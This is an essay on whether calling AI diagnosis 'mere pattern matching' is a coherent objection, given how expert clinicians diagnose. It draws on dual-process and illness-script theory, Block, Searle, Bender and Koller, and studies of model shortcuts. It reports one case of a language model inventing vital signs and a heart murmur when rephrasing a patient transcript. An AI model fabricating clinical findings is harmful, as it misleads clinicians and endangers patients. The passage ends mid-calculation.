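# Is "mere pattern matching" a coherent objection to AI diagnosis, given how expert clinicians diagnose?

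## The objection and the background it needs

Critics of medical AI often say that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only matches patterns and does not understand a patient's illness. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models "reason through medical problems or exploit statistical patterns in their training data", and tested them on exam questions whose correct answers they had replaced. News sites covered the experiment in August 2025 under headlines such as The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* and Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*.

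Practising doctors make the complaint too. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, quotes the Yale neurologist Lee Schwamm on the chatbot: "It is just really good at matching patterns and making predictions." Schwamm worries partly about where the information comes from. A patient who reports feeling dizzy may be about to faint, or may mean that the room is spinning. A "dead" arm may be numb or weak, and a doctor can prick it to find out, but the chatbot has only what someone gives it. Marc Succi, a doctor at Mass General Brigham in Boston who tests chatbots on clinical cases, goes further. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi says he believes the weakness is inherent in the design, because the models are "pattern predictors" and need a great deal of information before they can predict well. The American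 Bazaar's *The new triangle of trust in medicine* (2026) objects that the models "do not truly understand disease as physicians do". These complaints differ somewhat, and the next section separates them.

The usual answer, the same-standard reply, is that expert doctors also match patterns. They make many diagnoses by quickly recognizing a familiar clinical picture, with little step-by-step inference. If pattern matching disqualifies a model, it also disqualifies the expert, unless the critic can name some further difference between them.

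Some doctors accept the comparison. Parsons (2026), in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, writes that when a model matches symptoms to a likely disease, it does "essentially the same thing a doctor does". Parsons limits this to naming the disease and thinks that choosing a treatment works differently. Sokolov, a doctor with years in anaesthetics, admits in the podcast *Physician's Perspective* that a significant part of their own expertise "is actually pattern matching". Sokolov argues that the doctor's remaining role is to take responsibility for the decision. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right.

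Others accept that doctors recognise patterns but still object. In Science-Based Medicine's *Update on AI in the clinic*, the neurologist Steven Novella calls pattern recognition central to diagnosis but holds that AI lacks "any genuine understanding". What it lacks might be knowledge of mechanism, such as how high blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina. In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) say that eye specialists have always combined such knowledge with pattern recognition. They argue that image-reading software lacks this knowledge and so cannot reason about a case unlike those in its training data. It is less clear whether the same is true of a language model, which can recite the mechanism on request.

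### What a diagnosis involves

A diagnosis starts from findings, which include what the patient reports, what the doctor observes on examination, and test results. From these the doctor makes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and then chooses questions and tests that will move conditions up or down the list. *DxDirector*, a paper on a language model that runs this whole process, describes it as a loop that starts with a vague complaint and repeats the differential, tests and reinterpretation until the doctor can make a definite diagnosis.

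In some cases, doctors barely go through the loop. Suppose a man of seventy has a painful band of blisters running from his spine to the front of his chest, on the left side only. Most doctors will immediately think of shingles, because few other diseases look like that. The virus that causes chickenpox stays in the nerve roots for life after the first infection. When it becomes active again, often decades later, it usually travels down a single nerve to the skin, so the blisters fill the strip of skin which that nerve serves and stop at the midline.

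Suppose the same man sees the doctor three days earlier. The pain of shingles often comes before the rash, so he has a burning ache around the left side of his chest but no visible signs. The list of possible causes is long: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a cracked rib, a strained muscle, or shingles without a rash yet. The doctor considers danger as well as likelihood, because a missed heart attack could kill him by evening. The doctor therefore orders an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a blood test for damaged heart muscle early on. If both are normal, a heart attack becomes less likely. The doctor then learns that the man's skin hurts when his shirt brushes against it, which suggests a nerve problem. The doctor tells him to come back if a rash appears, and it does on the third day.

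### Recognition and analysis

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the doctor's task as gathering symptoms, weighing the evidence from tests and narrowing the field, "with some human instinct thrown in". Psychologists call much of that instinct pattern recognition, which means reaching a diagnosis quickly because the case resembles a known disease picture or a remembered patient, without deliberate step-by-step inference. The man with the blisters gets his diagnosis this way. Analytic reasoning is slow, deliberate diagnosis by testing hypotheses, weighing findings or working through causes. Diagnosing the man with pain and no rash requires much of it.

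Both fit into dual-process theory, which divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and deliberate. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, places pattern recognition in System 1 and attributes it to accumulated experience. Analysis is also limited by working memory, which holds facts while a person thinks about them. Greengrass puts its capacity at about four or five items, and one hospital admission can produce dozens of findings. Recognition largely avoids this limit because the doctor treats the whole picture as a single item.

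The theory does not require two separate systems, though the two labels suggest them. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, describe a range from rapid recognition to controlled reasoning. Where a doctor falls on it depends partly on the quality of the doctor's stored knowledge and partly on the complexity and ambiguity of the case, the stakes and the time available. An experienced doctor may do both within a minute, recognising shingles at a glance and then stopping to ask whether the man takes drugs that suppress his immune system, since that would make the infection more dangerous.

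### Illness scripts and exemplars

In the theory that Lubarsky and colleagues set out, the doctor compares the patient with an illness script, which is a stored picture of a disease. The script covers who gets the disease (the enabling conditions), what goes wrong in the body (the fault) and how it shows (the consequences). For shingles, the enabling conditions are a past infection with the chickenpox virus, together with older age or a weakened immune system. The fault is the virus becoming active again in a nerve root, and the consequences are pain and then blisters in a strip on one side of the body.

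A script gives a doctor expectations as well as the name of a disease. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, a young woman comes in clutching the left side of her head and says that her headache started slowly. The doctor's migraine script becomes active before he decides to think about it, and he expects the pain to be severe and throbbing, and light to hurt. He asks, and her answers fit. He may then assume, without asking, that sleep relieves her headaches, because that is also part of the script. If she had a fever, it would bring to mind a second script, for brain abscess, and he would have to weigh each new fact against both.

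This account partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. Slow reasoning draws on the same scripts as fast recognition, so an expert's analysis also depends on stored patterns. Script theory locates expertise mainly in the content and organisation of knowledge, and much less in general problem-solving skill. Both points support the same-standard reply. Critics can point to the fault in the middle of the script, which is causal knowledge about why the findings go together. A bare list of symptoms that tend to occur together would lack that knowledge. The theory does not settle whether doctors use it at all while they are recognising a rash, which is a question for experiments.

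A doctor may also recognise a case by comparing it with a single remembered one, called an exemplar. A doctor who once sent a man home with a supposed pulled muscle, and saw him return with a band of blisters, may think of shingles the next time a patient has burning pain on one side, well before the textbook signs appear. The resemblance that triggers the memory can also be non-medical, such as the patient's job or the way he sat. Lubarsky and colleagues include such memories in the script itself, which in their account links general disease categories to specific examples.

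### How a language model produces a diagnosis

A language model is a system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, includes both general models used for clinical work, such as GPT and Llama, and models trained specially on biomedical text.

The first stage of training needs a very large body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it:

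$$P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over billions of repetitions, a great deal of medicine ends up in the parameters in some form. Parsons gives the example of "pneumonia", which reliably follows certain descriptions in the medical literature, such as fever with a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray. "Shingles" follows "blisters" and "one side of the trunk" in the same way.

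After this stage, a model only continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, typically on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it answers questions. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* describes its output as a chain of thought in text, followed by the response. An ordinary model can write out its steps too, but users have to ask it to, a technique that researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.

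When someone types in the case of the man with the blisters, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. "Shingles", or its medical name "herpes zoster", will probably get the highest probability immediately. For the man with pain and no rash, the probability is spread over many possible continuations, and a reasoning model will typically write several paragraphs before answering, about his age, the danger to his heart and what a normal ECG would mean. Those paragraphs become part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so they can change the answer, but they may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

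This mechanism does not prove the critics' case, though they often treat it as if it did. One critic told the German broadcaster DW that language models are "statistically predicting the next most likely word", and *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* attributes the models' exam success to "probabilistic pattern completion over text". Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, call the models "sophisticated pattern-matching engines" that produce something close to a differential diagnosis without understanding the disease process. That conclusion may be right, but next-token prediction describes the task on which developers first train the model and the form of its output, not what the model computes to make each prediction. A system could in principle get better at predicting the last line of a case report by representing something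 about the disease.

Much medical AI is not a language model. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, and its developers train it on examples that are already correctly labeled. *What Exactly Do We Mean by "AI" in Medicine?* (Ashoo, 2026) explains the method with ECG tracings. An older machine measures the intervals in a tracing and applies written criteria for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A learning program instead gets millions of tracings labeled as atrial fibrillation and finds what they have in common. Hanhart and colleagues describe the same approach in IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018. It takes a photograph of the retina and reports whether the patient has diabetic eye disease that needs referral.

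A classifier for rashes might label the man's blisters correctly, but three days earlier there would have been nothing to photograph. The two kinds of system are now less distinct, since models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro accept images as well as text. The objection still fits a classifier more easily, because a classifier does one narrow task and gives no argument for its label, so less of what it does looks like anything other than recognition.

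### From a test score to the next patient

A hospital choosing a diagnostic system knows how the system scored on past cases and wants to know how it will do on new patients. A good score justifies trust only to the extent that whatever produced the right answers will still work on those patients. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, ranked the medical use of AI chatbots as the most significant health technology hazard for 2026.

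Bedi and colleagues ask the question because, they argue, a system that reasons should cope with an unfamiliar case, while one that exploits familiar patterns may fail on it. In an interview for *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025), Bedi compared the models to "a student who aces practice tests" and then fails when the wording changes. The contrast between reasoning and pattern recognition is a little too sharp, because recognition based on good scripts also extends to patients the doctor has never met. But the worry is sound. Suppose a model gets every exam question on shingles right because the questions nearly always mention a band of blisters. It will do well with a patient who has the blisters, but its score doesn't show how it would have handled him three days earlier, before they appeared. A second model that had learned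 how the virus, nerve and pain are connected could earn the same score and deserve more trust.

Medical schools face a version of this gap, because a licensing exam does not show how a candidate arrived at an answer. But examiners know roughly how people learn medicine, and a young doctor who passes has also spent years on the wards under supervision. Much of that background is missing for a language model, so any judgment of its ability has to depend more on the test score.

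## What "mere pattern matching" could mean

Written out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A language model reaches its diagnoses by matching patterns.
2. Diagnoses that come from matching patterns do not deserve trust.
3. Therefore a language model's diagnoses do not deserve trust.

Someone who gives the same-standard reply can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2, because premise 2 would also count against the doctor who recognizes shingles at a glance. Hardly anyone accepts that result, so premise 2 is false as it stands. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the same argument about understanding in general, noting that human thought involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and that nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

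The reply has support in psychology. Herbert Simon, who helped found both AI research and the study of expertise, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. If Simon is right, an expert who diagnoses at a glance is using only recognition, so there is no further ability for a model to lack.

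But the reply proves less than some people who use it think, because it removes one reason to distrust the model without giving any reason to trust it. Patients trust doctors partly because of their training and record, and a bad doctor also recognises patterns, but the wrong ones. The word "pattern" is also broad enough to cover both a strip of blisters and a regularity in the order of words, so a doctor and a model could both match patterns and have little else in common.

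The critic will naturally add the word "mere", meaning that experts match patterns but also have something else, X, which the model lacks. The critic then has to show that experts have X and use it when they diagnose, that the model lacks it, and (if the conclusion is still about trust) that a system without X gets more diagnoses wrong.

Many versions of the objection never name an X and only describe the model at a low level, as a next-word predictor. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) replies that one could equally say the model doesn't even predict words and only crunches numbers. But crunching numbers doesn't stop it from predicting words, and predicting words may not stop it from doing something further. A brain can also be described at a low level, as cells that only fire. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call arguing from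 a low-level description in this way the Redescription Fallacy.

Forty years ago, the best-known complaint was the opposite, that computers only follow rules whereas experts rely on recognition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made this argument in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They thought that beginners work from rules and that experts have largely stopped using them. They were criticising expert systems, which were programs with hand-written if-then rules, some of them for medical diagnosis. The two complaints are compatible, since a rule-following program and a language model work differently and could lack different things. Still, the brothers took recognition to be the mark of an expert, so it is odd that it is now treated as a sign that a program lacks real expertise.

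X could stand for at least five things, each of which gives a different reading of the objection. The table applies these readings to the man whose shingles began as pain without a rash.

| Reading | What the model supposedly lacks | How that would show in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Inference, as opposed to recognition | It names shingles from the blisters but cannot work through the pain without a rash |
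| Content | Patterns built from medically relevant features | It answers "shingles" because of how exam questions about old men with one-sided pain are usually worded |
| Grounding | Contact with patients | It has processed the words "burning pain" countless times and has never examined a chest |
| Monitoring | A check on whether the pattern fits | It keeps answering "shingles" after the heart tests come back abnormal |
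| Comprehension | Understanding | It gets everything right and still has no idea what shingles is |

### Process: recognition without inference

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that only looks things up. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second line. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on. Its answers are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

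The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Block puts the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10<sup>15</sup>, a figure he admits is arbitrary. An hour's conversation has room for about a hundred sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That is fair enough in a dispute about definitions, but a hospital is dealing with a machine that exists. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues from arithmetic that a finite rulebook cannot be a look-up table all the way through. People can ask for the product of any two numbers, so the rulebook must contain a method for multiplying.

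A system could more easily pass a medical exam from memory, because there are fairly few ways to ask about shingles in a licensing exam, and a system with a huge memory could have stored most of them. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They conclude that models up to GPT-4 can reproduce long stretches of their training text but can also blend patterns from it into something new.

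Block also considered the possibility that people work like the machine, which is a version of the same-standard reply. He wasn't sure what he would say if they did, but he thought the evidence from psychology was overwhelmingly against it. Doctors who diagnose from a remembered case do rely on retrieval, but a new patient never matches the old one in every detail, so even this kind of recognition has to generalize to cases the doctor hasn't met. Language models also generalize, so the useful question about process is how far each can go before it needs inference.

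To find out, a tester needs cases that resemble nothing in memory. Suppose the tester invents a virus that lives in the nerves on both sides of the spine and causes numbness without pain, explains this to the model, and asks which of three patients has it. A system that only recognises would tend to pick the patient with ordinary shingles. If the model chose correctly across many such inventions, that would be strong evidence against the process reading. A fluent written argument would be weaker evidence, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. *Critique of impure reason* distinguishes the "reasoning outcome", reaching a conclusion, from "reasoning behaviour", the logic that leads to it, and finds that most work on medical models examines only outcomes.

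Even if the process reading were true, it would have little force against using a model where cues reliably predict the diagnosis. Daniel Kahneman, who studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions worked, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes reliably, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback. Neither condition requires inference. A one-sided strip of blisters is a very reliable cue for shingles, so a system that could only recognise shingles rashes might deserve complete trust with them. Chest pain without a rash is a much less reliable cue because it can have many causes, so the process reading is an objection to using a model in cases like that.

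### Content: the wrong features

A system can be good at recognising patterns and still rely on the wrong ones. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the statements were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model from Google, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

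"Not" was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what the question is about. In medicine, the equivalent would be a phrase that exam writers use when the answer is shingles. To test for a shortcut, a researcher can reword the question while keeping the medical facts the same, then change a decisive finding while keeping the rest of the wording. The content reading is supported if the model's answer depends on the wording, but a change in the answer when the finding changes counts against it. This reading bears on reliability because a model that relies on shortcuts may fail when a patient describes the pain in his own words.

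The charge that a model relies on spurious correlations is hard to refute completely. BERT was small by present standards, and Mitchell and Krakauer point out that much larger models can absorb correlations too subtle for any examiner to notice. Perhaps every test contains such correlations. But the two also ask when it stops making sense to call a correlation spurious. A correlation that still holds for new patients, in other hospitals and when cases are worded differently is a diagnostic sign. Doctors also respond to features with no medical meaning, such as a patient's resemblance to someone they treated last year, so the critic needs to show that the model does so more often or with worse results.

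Shortcuts are one way in which a good score can mislead. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe another. They start from the question of why exams work on people at all. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. In their notation, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, and an interpretation is a function

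$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$$

that marks each string as a valid or invalid use of it. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ with this property:

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

A person who misunderstands a concept will get at least one of its keystone questions wrong. If models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, they can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

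They used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

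A critic of medical AI fears something close to this, a model that can recite the definition of shingles but can't pick out the patient who has it. However, the concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would not have made the models' mistakes, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. The researchers anticipated part of this worry and made the keystone harder, so that a model also had to classify several examples correctly, but its performance on further examples improved only modestly. All seven models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The point about exams doesn't depend on those percentages, because a medical licensing exam is a keystone for people and whether it is one for models has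 to be tested separately.

In another version of the content reading, the model uses real medical features but lacks knowledge of the causes connecting them. Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human concepts include causal models, which let people predict, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and test their ideas by intervening. A doctor who knows how the shingles virus reaches the skin can work out that it may spread beyond the usual strip of skin in a man with a failing immune system. A system with only a list of typical findings might mistake the spreading rash for something else. A tester could check for causal knowledge by changing one part of the mechanism and asking what would follow.

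In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors themselves regularly rely on treatments whose workings nobody understands. Doctors gave aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation. Plausible causal theories have also led doctors to treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London would rather have careful evidence that an AI system is accurate for a defined use than an explanation of how it reaches its conclusions.

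His examples are mainly treatments, where a trial can replace causal knowledge because it measures directly whether patients get better. The equivalent in diagnosis is checking a system's answers against what each patient turned out to have. Where that evidence covers patients like the one being diagnosed, London's argument seems right to me, or at least hard to resist, and a lack of causal knowledge is no reason to distrust the system. The argument helps less with the man whose rash has spread if the study included nobody like him.

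### Grounding: words without patients

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Form is the marks on the page or the sounds in the air. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, in the first place what the speaker wants to get across. They write it as a set of pairs,

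$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ the communicative intents that they can evoke. To understand is to get from the expression to the intent. Training text contains only the $E$ side of the pairs, they argue, and no amount of it will supply the other.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, use to send each other messages. The octopus learns to predict their replies, then one day cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. But when the person at the other end is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus, which has never come across a stick or a bear, can't help. GPT-2, a 2019 model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same emergency.

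GPT-2's failure is weak evidence about later models, and the argument never depended on it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the premise that meaning comes from reference to things. They argue that much of it comes from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. "Shingles" would get its meaning partly from its links to "chickenpox", "nerve" and "blister". If so, a description of a model's training data could not settle whether its words have meaning, and one would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies to the argument with experiments. Language models and vision models both represent things as lists of numbers, and a simple mathematical transformation can align a text-only model's lists with a vision model's well enough to find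 the right picture for a word. By analogy, an octopus that could see the objects might eventually work out which word went with which.

Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs or other data that tie words to the world, so the strict argument does not apply to models that also learn from images. They concede, too, that a system that has not learned meaning might score well on tasks where nobody expects perfection, and diagnosis is such a task.

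What remains for medicine is a more practical worry about the gap between patients and what people write about them. Williams, Kabir and Nakhooda (2026), in *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare*, illustrate it with invented figures. Suppose that 80% of patients with heart failure are short of breath, but that heart specialists record it in 90% of their patients and general hospital doctors, who are in more of a hurry, in 60%. If the specialists see 40% of the patients, the records will show

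$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.72$$

A system that learns from these records will estimate 72%, and a million more records will only narrow its estimate around the wrong number. Williams and colleagues conclude that no learner could learn to diagnose reliably from such data. That conclusion is too strong, because a figure of 72% instead of 80% would seldom change a diagnosis, and general language models also learn from textbooks and research papers. Some of their argument would also count against doctors. They object that records leave out people who never sought care, but doctors don't see those people on hospital wards either.

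In another example, which is harder to dismiss, they asked a language model to rephrase the transcript of a hospital conversation with a woman who had heart failure. The model's note included a blood pressure of 140/90, a heart rate of 120 and a heart murmur, none of which anybody had mentioned. Notes about heart failure typically contain such findings. Doctors fill gaps from a script too, like the one who assumed that sleep would relieve a migraine, but a doctor who writes down a blood pressure has normally measured it.

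Kahneman and Klein's second condition, practice with good feedback, raises a related difficulty. A doctor who sent the man home with a pulled muscle learns of the mistake if the man returns covered in blisters, but learns nothing if he goes to another clinic. A language model gets an enormous amount of feedback in training, but in the first stage that feedback corrects its prediction of the next word. It corrects the diagnosis only where the text goes on to record how the case turned out.

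The grounding reading would gain support if a model did well on written cases but badly on the same patients before a doctor had written them up. In the shingles case, much of the evidence for the diagnosis is that the patient's skin hurt when his shirt brushed it, and someone had to ask about that and decide to record it. A fair test would separate the effects of the model's training from those of the information it was given about the patient, since a doctor with only the written summary would miss things too. If the model did as well as doctors when working from the patient's own words, photographs and raw test results, its lack of ward training would no longer be a reason to doubt its diagnoses.

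### Monitoring: not noticing the misfit

Any system that relies on patterns will sometimes match a patient to the wrong one. Williams and colleagues say that a diagnosing system must therefore keep checking its current answer, and that language models cannot. They argue that medical exams miss this problem because they "test pattern recognition, not the dynamic, self-correcting reasoning clinicians employ". This version of the objection is attractive because it doesn't fault experts for recognizing patterns quickly. A doctor can think of shingles at once, then drop the idea when a blood test shows damage to the heart muscle.

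The critic can't assume that doctors reliably do so, because that is a question of fact. Kahneman and Klein agreed that a person's strong feeling of confidence doesn't prove their judgement is sound. An expert whose intuition has failed may feel just as sure as one whose intuition has worked.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a check of this kind on models. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its answer in a separate query and asked which it was. On a scale where 0 means the model's answers were always consistent and 1 means they were no more consistent than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did much better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. In one case GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly but wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it answered that they didn't.

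A model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks on concepts it had defined correctly. A test of monitoring therefore has to compare the model's answers with the facts. One way is to present the man's case in stages, starting with the burning pain and adding the abnormal heart tests later, and see whether the model drops the shingles diagnosis when it should. The model should also keep the diagnosis when a new finding is trivial, because a system that changed its diagnosis after every finding would pass the first half of the test. Another way is to have the model rate its confidence in many cases and check whether the ratings are lower for the cases it gets wrong.

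Poor monitoring directly affects reliability, but the effect depends on how people use the system. A model with poor monitoring could still be right more often than a doctor. But a doctor who works with it needs to know which answers to check, and a model that expresses the same confidence in every answer doesn't help with that.

### Comprehension: right answers without understanding

The comprehension reading is the most sweeping. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so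 running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories using stored "scripts". From a script about restaurants, it could work out that a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had not eaten it. The program Searle was attacking filled gaps in a story much as a doctor fills gaps in a case, and the theory of illness scripts descends from the same research.

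Some of Searle's critics say that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules, does. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and still nothing in him would understand Chinese. Others say that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera only sends the man more symbols. A third group asks how anyone knows that other people understand, except by their behaviour, which is a philosophical version of the same-standard reply. Searle responds that his argument is about what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

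Philosophers have not settled whether language models can understand. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% said that a model trained only on text could one day understand language in some non-trivial sense. Sceptics have since drawn finer distinctions. Yildirim and Paul, as described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), use "instrumental knowledge" for a grasp of statistical connections that is good enough for useful prediction but is not human conceptual understanding. On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that two common strategies for denying that models have minds both tend to assume what they set out to prove. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it premature to rule out understanding, partly because the capacities in question vary by degree even among people.

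For diagnosis, whether Searle's argument succeeds matters less than how broadly it applies. It applies to every program, including one that reasoned flawlessly from the biology of the virus to the pain in the man's chest. Someone who objects to "mere pattern matching" on Searle's grounds would have to object equally to a machine that never matched a pattern.

The other is that Searle assumes perfect performance. The room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so no set of diagnoses could confirm or refute the claim that nothing inside understands. If critics propose a test for understanding, such as applying a definition or predicting how a weak immune system will affect a rash, they are making a claim about process or content, which evidence can settle. Without a test, the comprehension reading may still matter to a patient who wants somebody to grasp what he is going through,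 but he can't use it to judge which of two systems is more likely to suggest shingles before the blisters appear.

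## What doctors do while diagnosing: think-aloud, eye-movement and brain-imaging studies

On the process reading of the objection, expert doctors draw inferences, while language models only recognise patterns. Researchers can check the claim about doctors by watching them work. Two groups, at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada, began doing so in the early 1970s.

### Hypotheses come early

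The Michigan group published its results in the book *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). The doctors in its studies interviewed people trained to play patients, and said what they were thinking as they went. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that the McMaster group filmed the visit, then played back the tape and asked the doctor to recall what he had been thinking.

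Broadly, both groups saw doctors think of several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then gather facts that would confirm them or rule them out. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. A speaker in a University of Oxford podcast (2013) says doctors usually form three to five early hypotheses. The doctor who saw the man with chest pain and no rash worked this way.

Most of the early studies used subspecialists, who may not think like family doctors. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, therefore picked 18 family doctors and 19 general internists (specialists in adult medicine) at random, and gave them simulated patients with one of four problems. Over 62 visits, these doctors also formed several hypotheses early and let them guide their questions, rather than working through a routine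 list before thinking about the diagnosis. Those who formed accurate hypotheses early tended to make more accurate diagnoses.

Doctors' first guesses are often good. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter (1988)* covers 119 primary care visits. In 78% of them, the doctor thought of the "correct" diagnosis from just the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. In another 16%, the doctor thought of it after hearing the rest of the patient's story. The physical examination and quick laboratory tests added few correct ideas and mainly eliminated wrong ones. The correct diagnosis only had to be among the doctor's hypotheses, which makes the 78% a little less impressive. A doctor who hears "chest pain" and thinks of four common causes will often have included the right one.

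In a dissertation at Michigan State, Allal concluded that doctors mostly retrieve these first ideas by direct association, where the symptom brings the disease to mind without a planned search through the possibilities. If so, recognition and hypothesis testing are not really rivals, because the doctor needs recognition to supply the hypotheses to test.

### The same method at every level

Elstein and his colleagues had hoped to find the method that makes a doctor an expert, so that medical schools could teach it. But the method doctors used did not distinguish the experts from the others, and students used it too.

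Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem‐solving by medical students*, studied how students' reasoning changed during training. They observed students from three classes with a simulated patient, and followed another 22 students year by year into their first year after graduation. The students' diagnoses improved with training, but most measures of how they reasoned did not change. Only one process measure, a score for the content of the students' hypotheses, rose with both training and success. In Norman's summary, experts generated better hypotheses than novices, but did not generate more of them or generate them faster.

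A second result also counted against a general skill of reasoning. Elstein's group found that a doctor who did well on one case did not reliably do well on the next. According to Norman, the typical correlation between scores on two problems was between 0.1 and 0.3. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for, so even at the top of that range

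$$r^2 = 0.3^2 = 0.09$$

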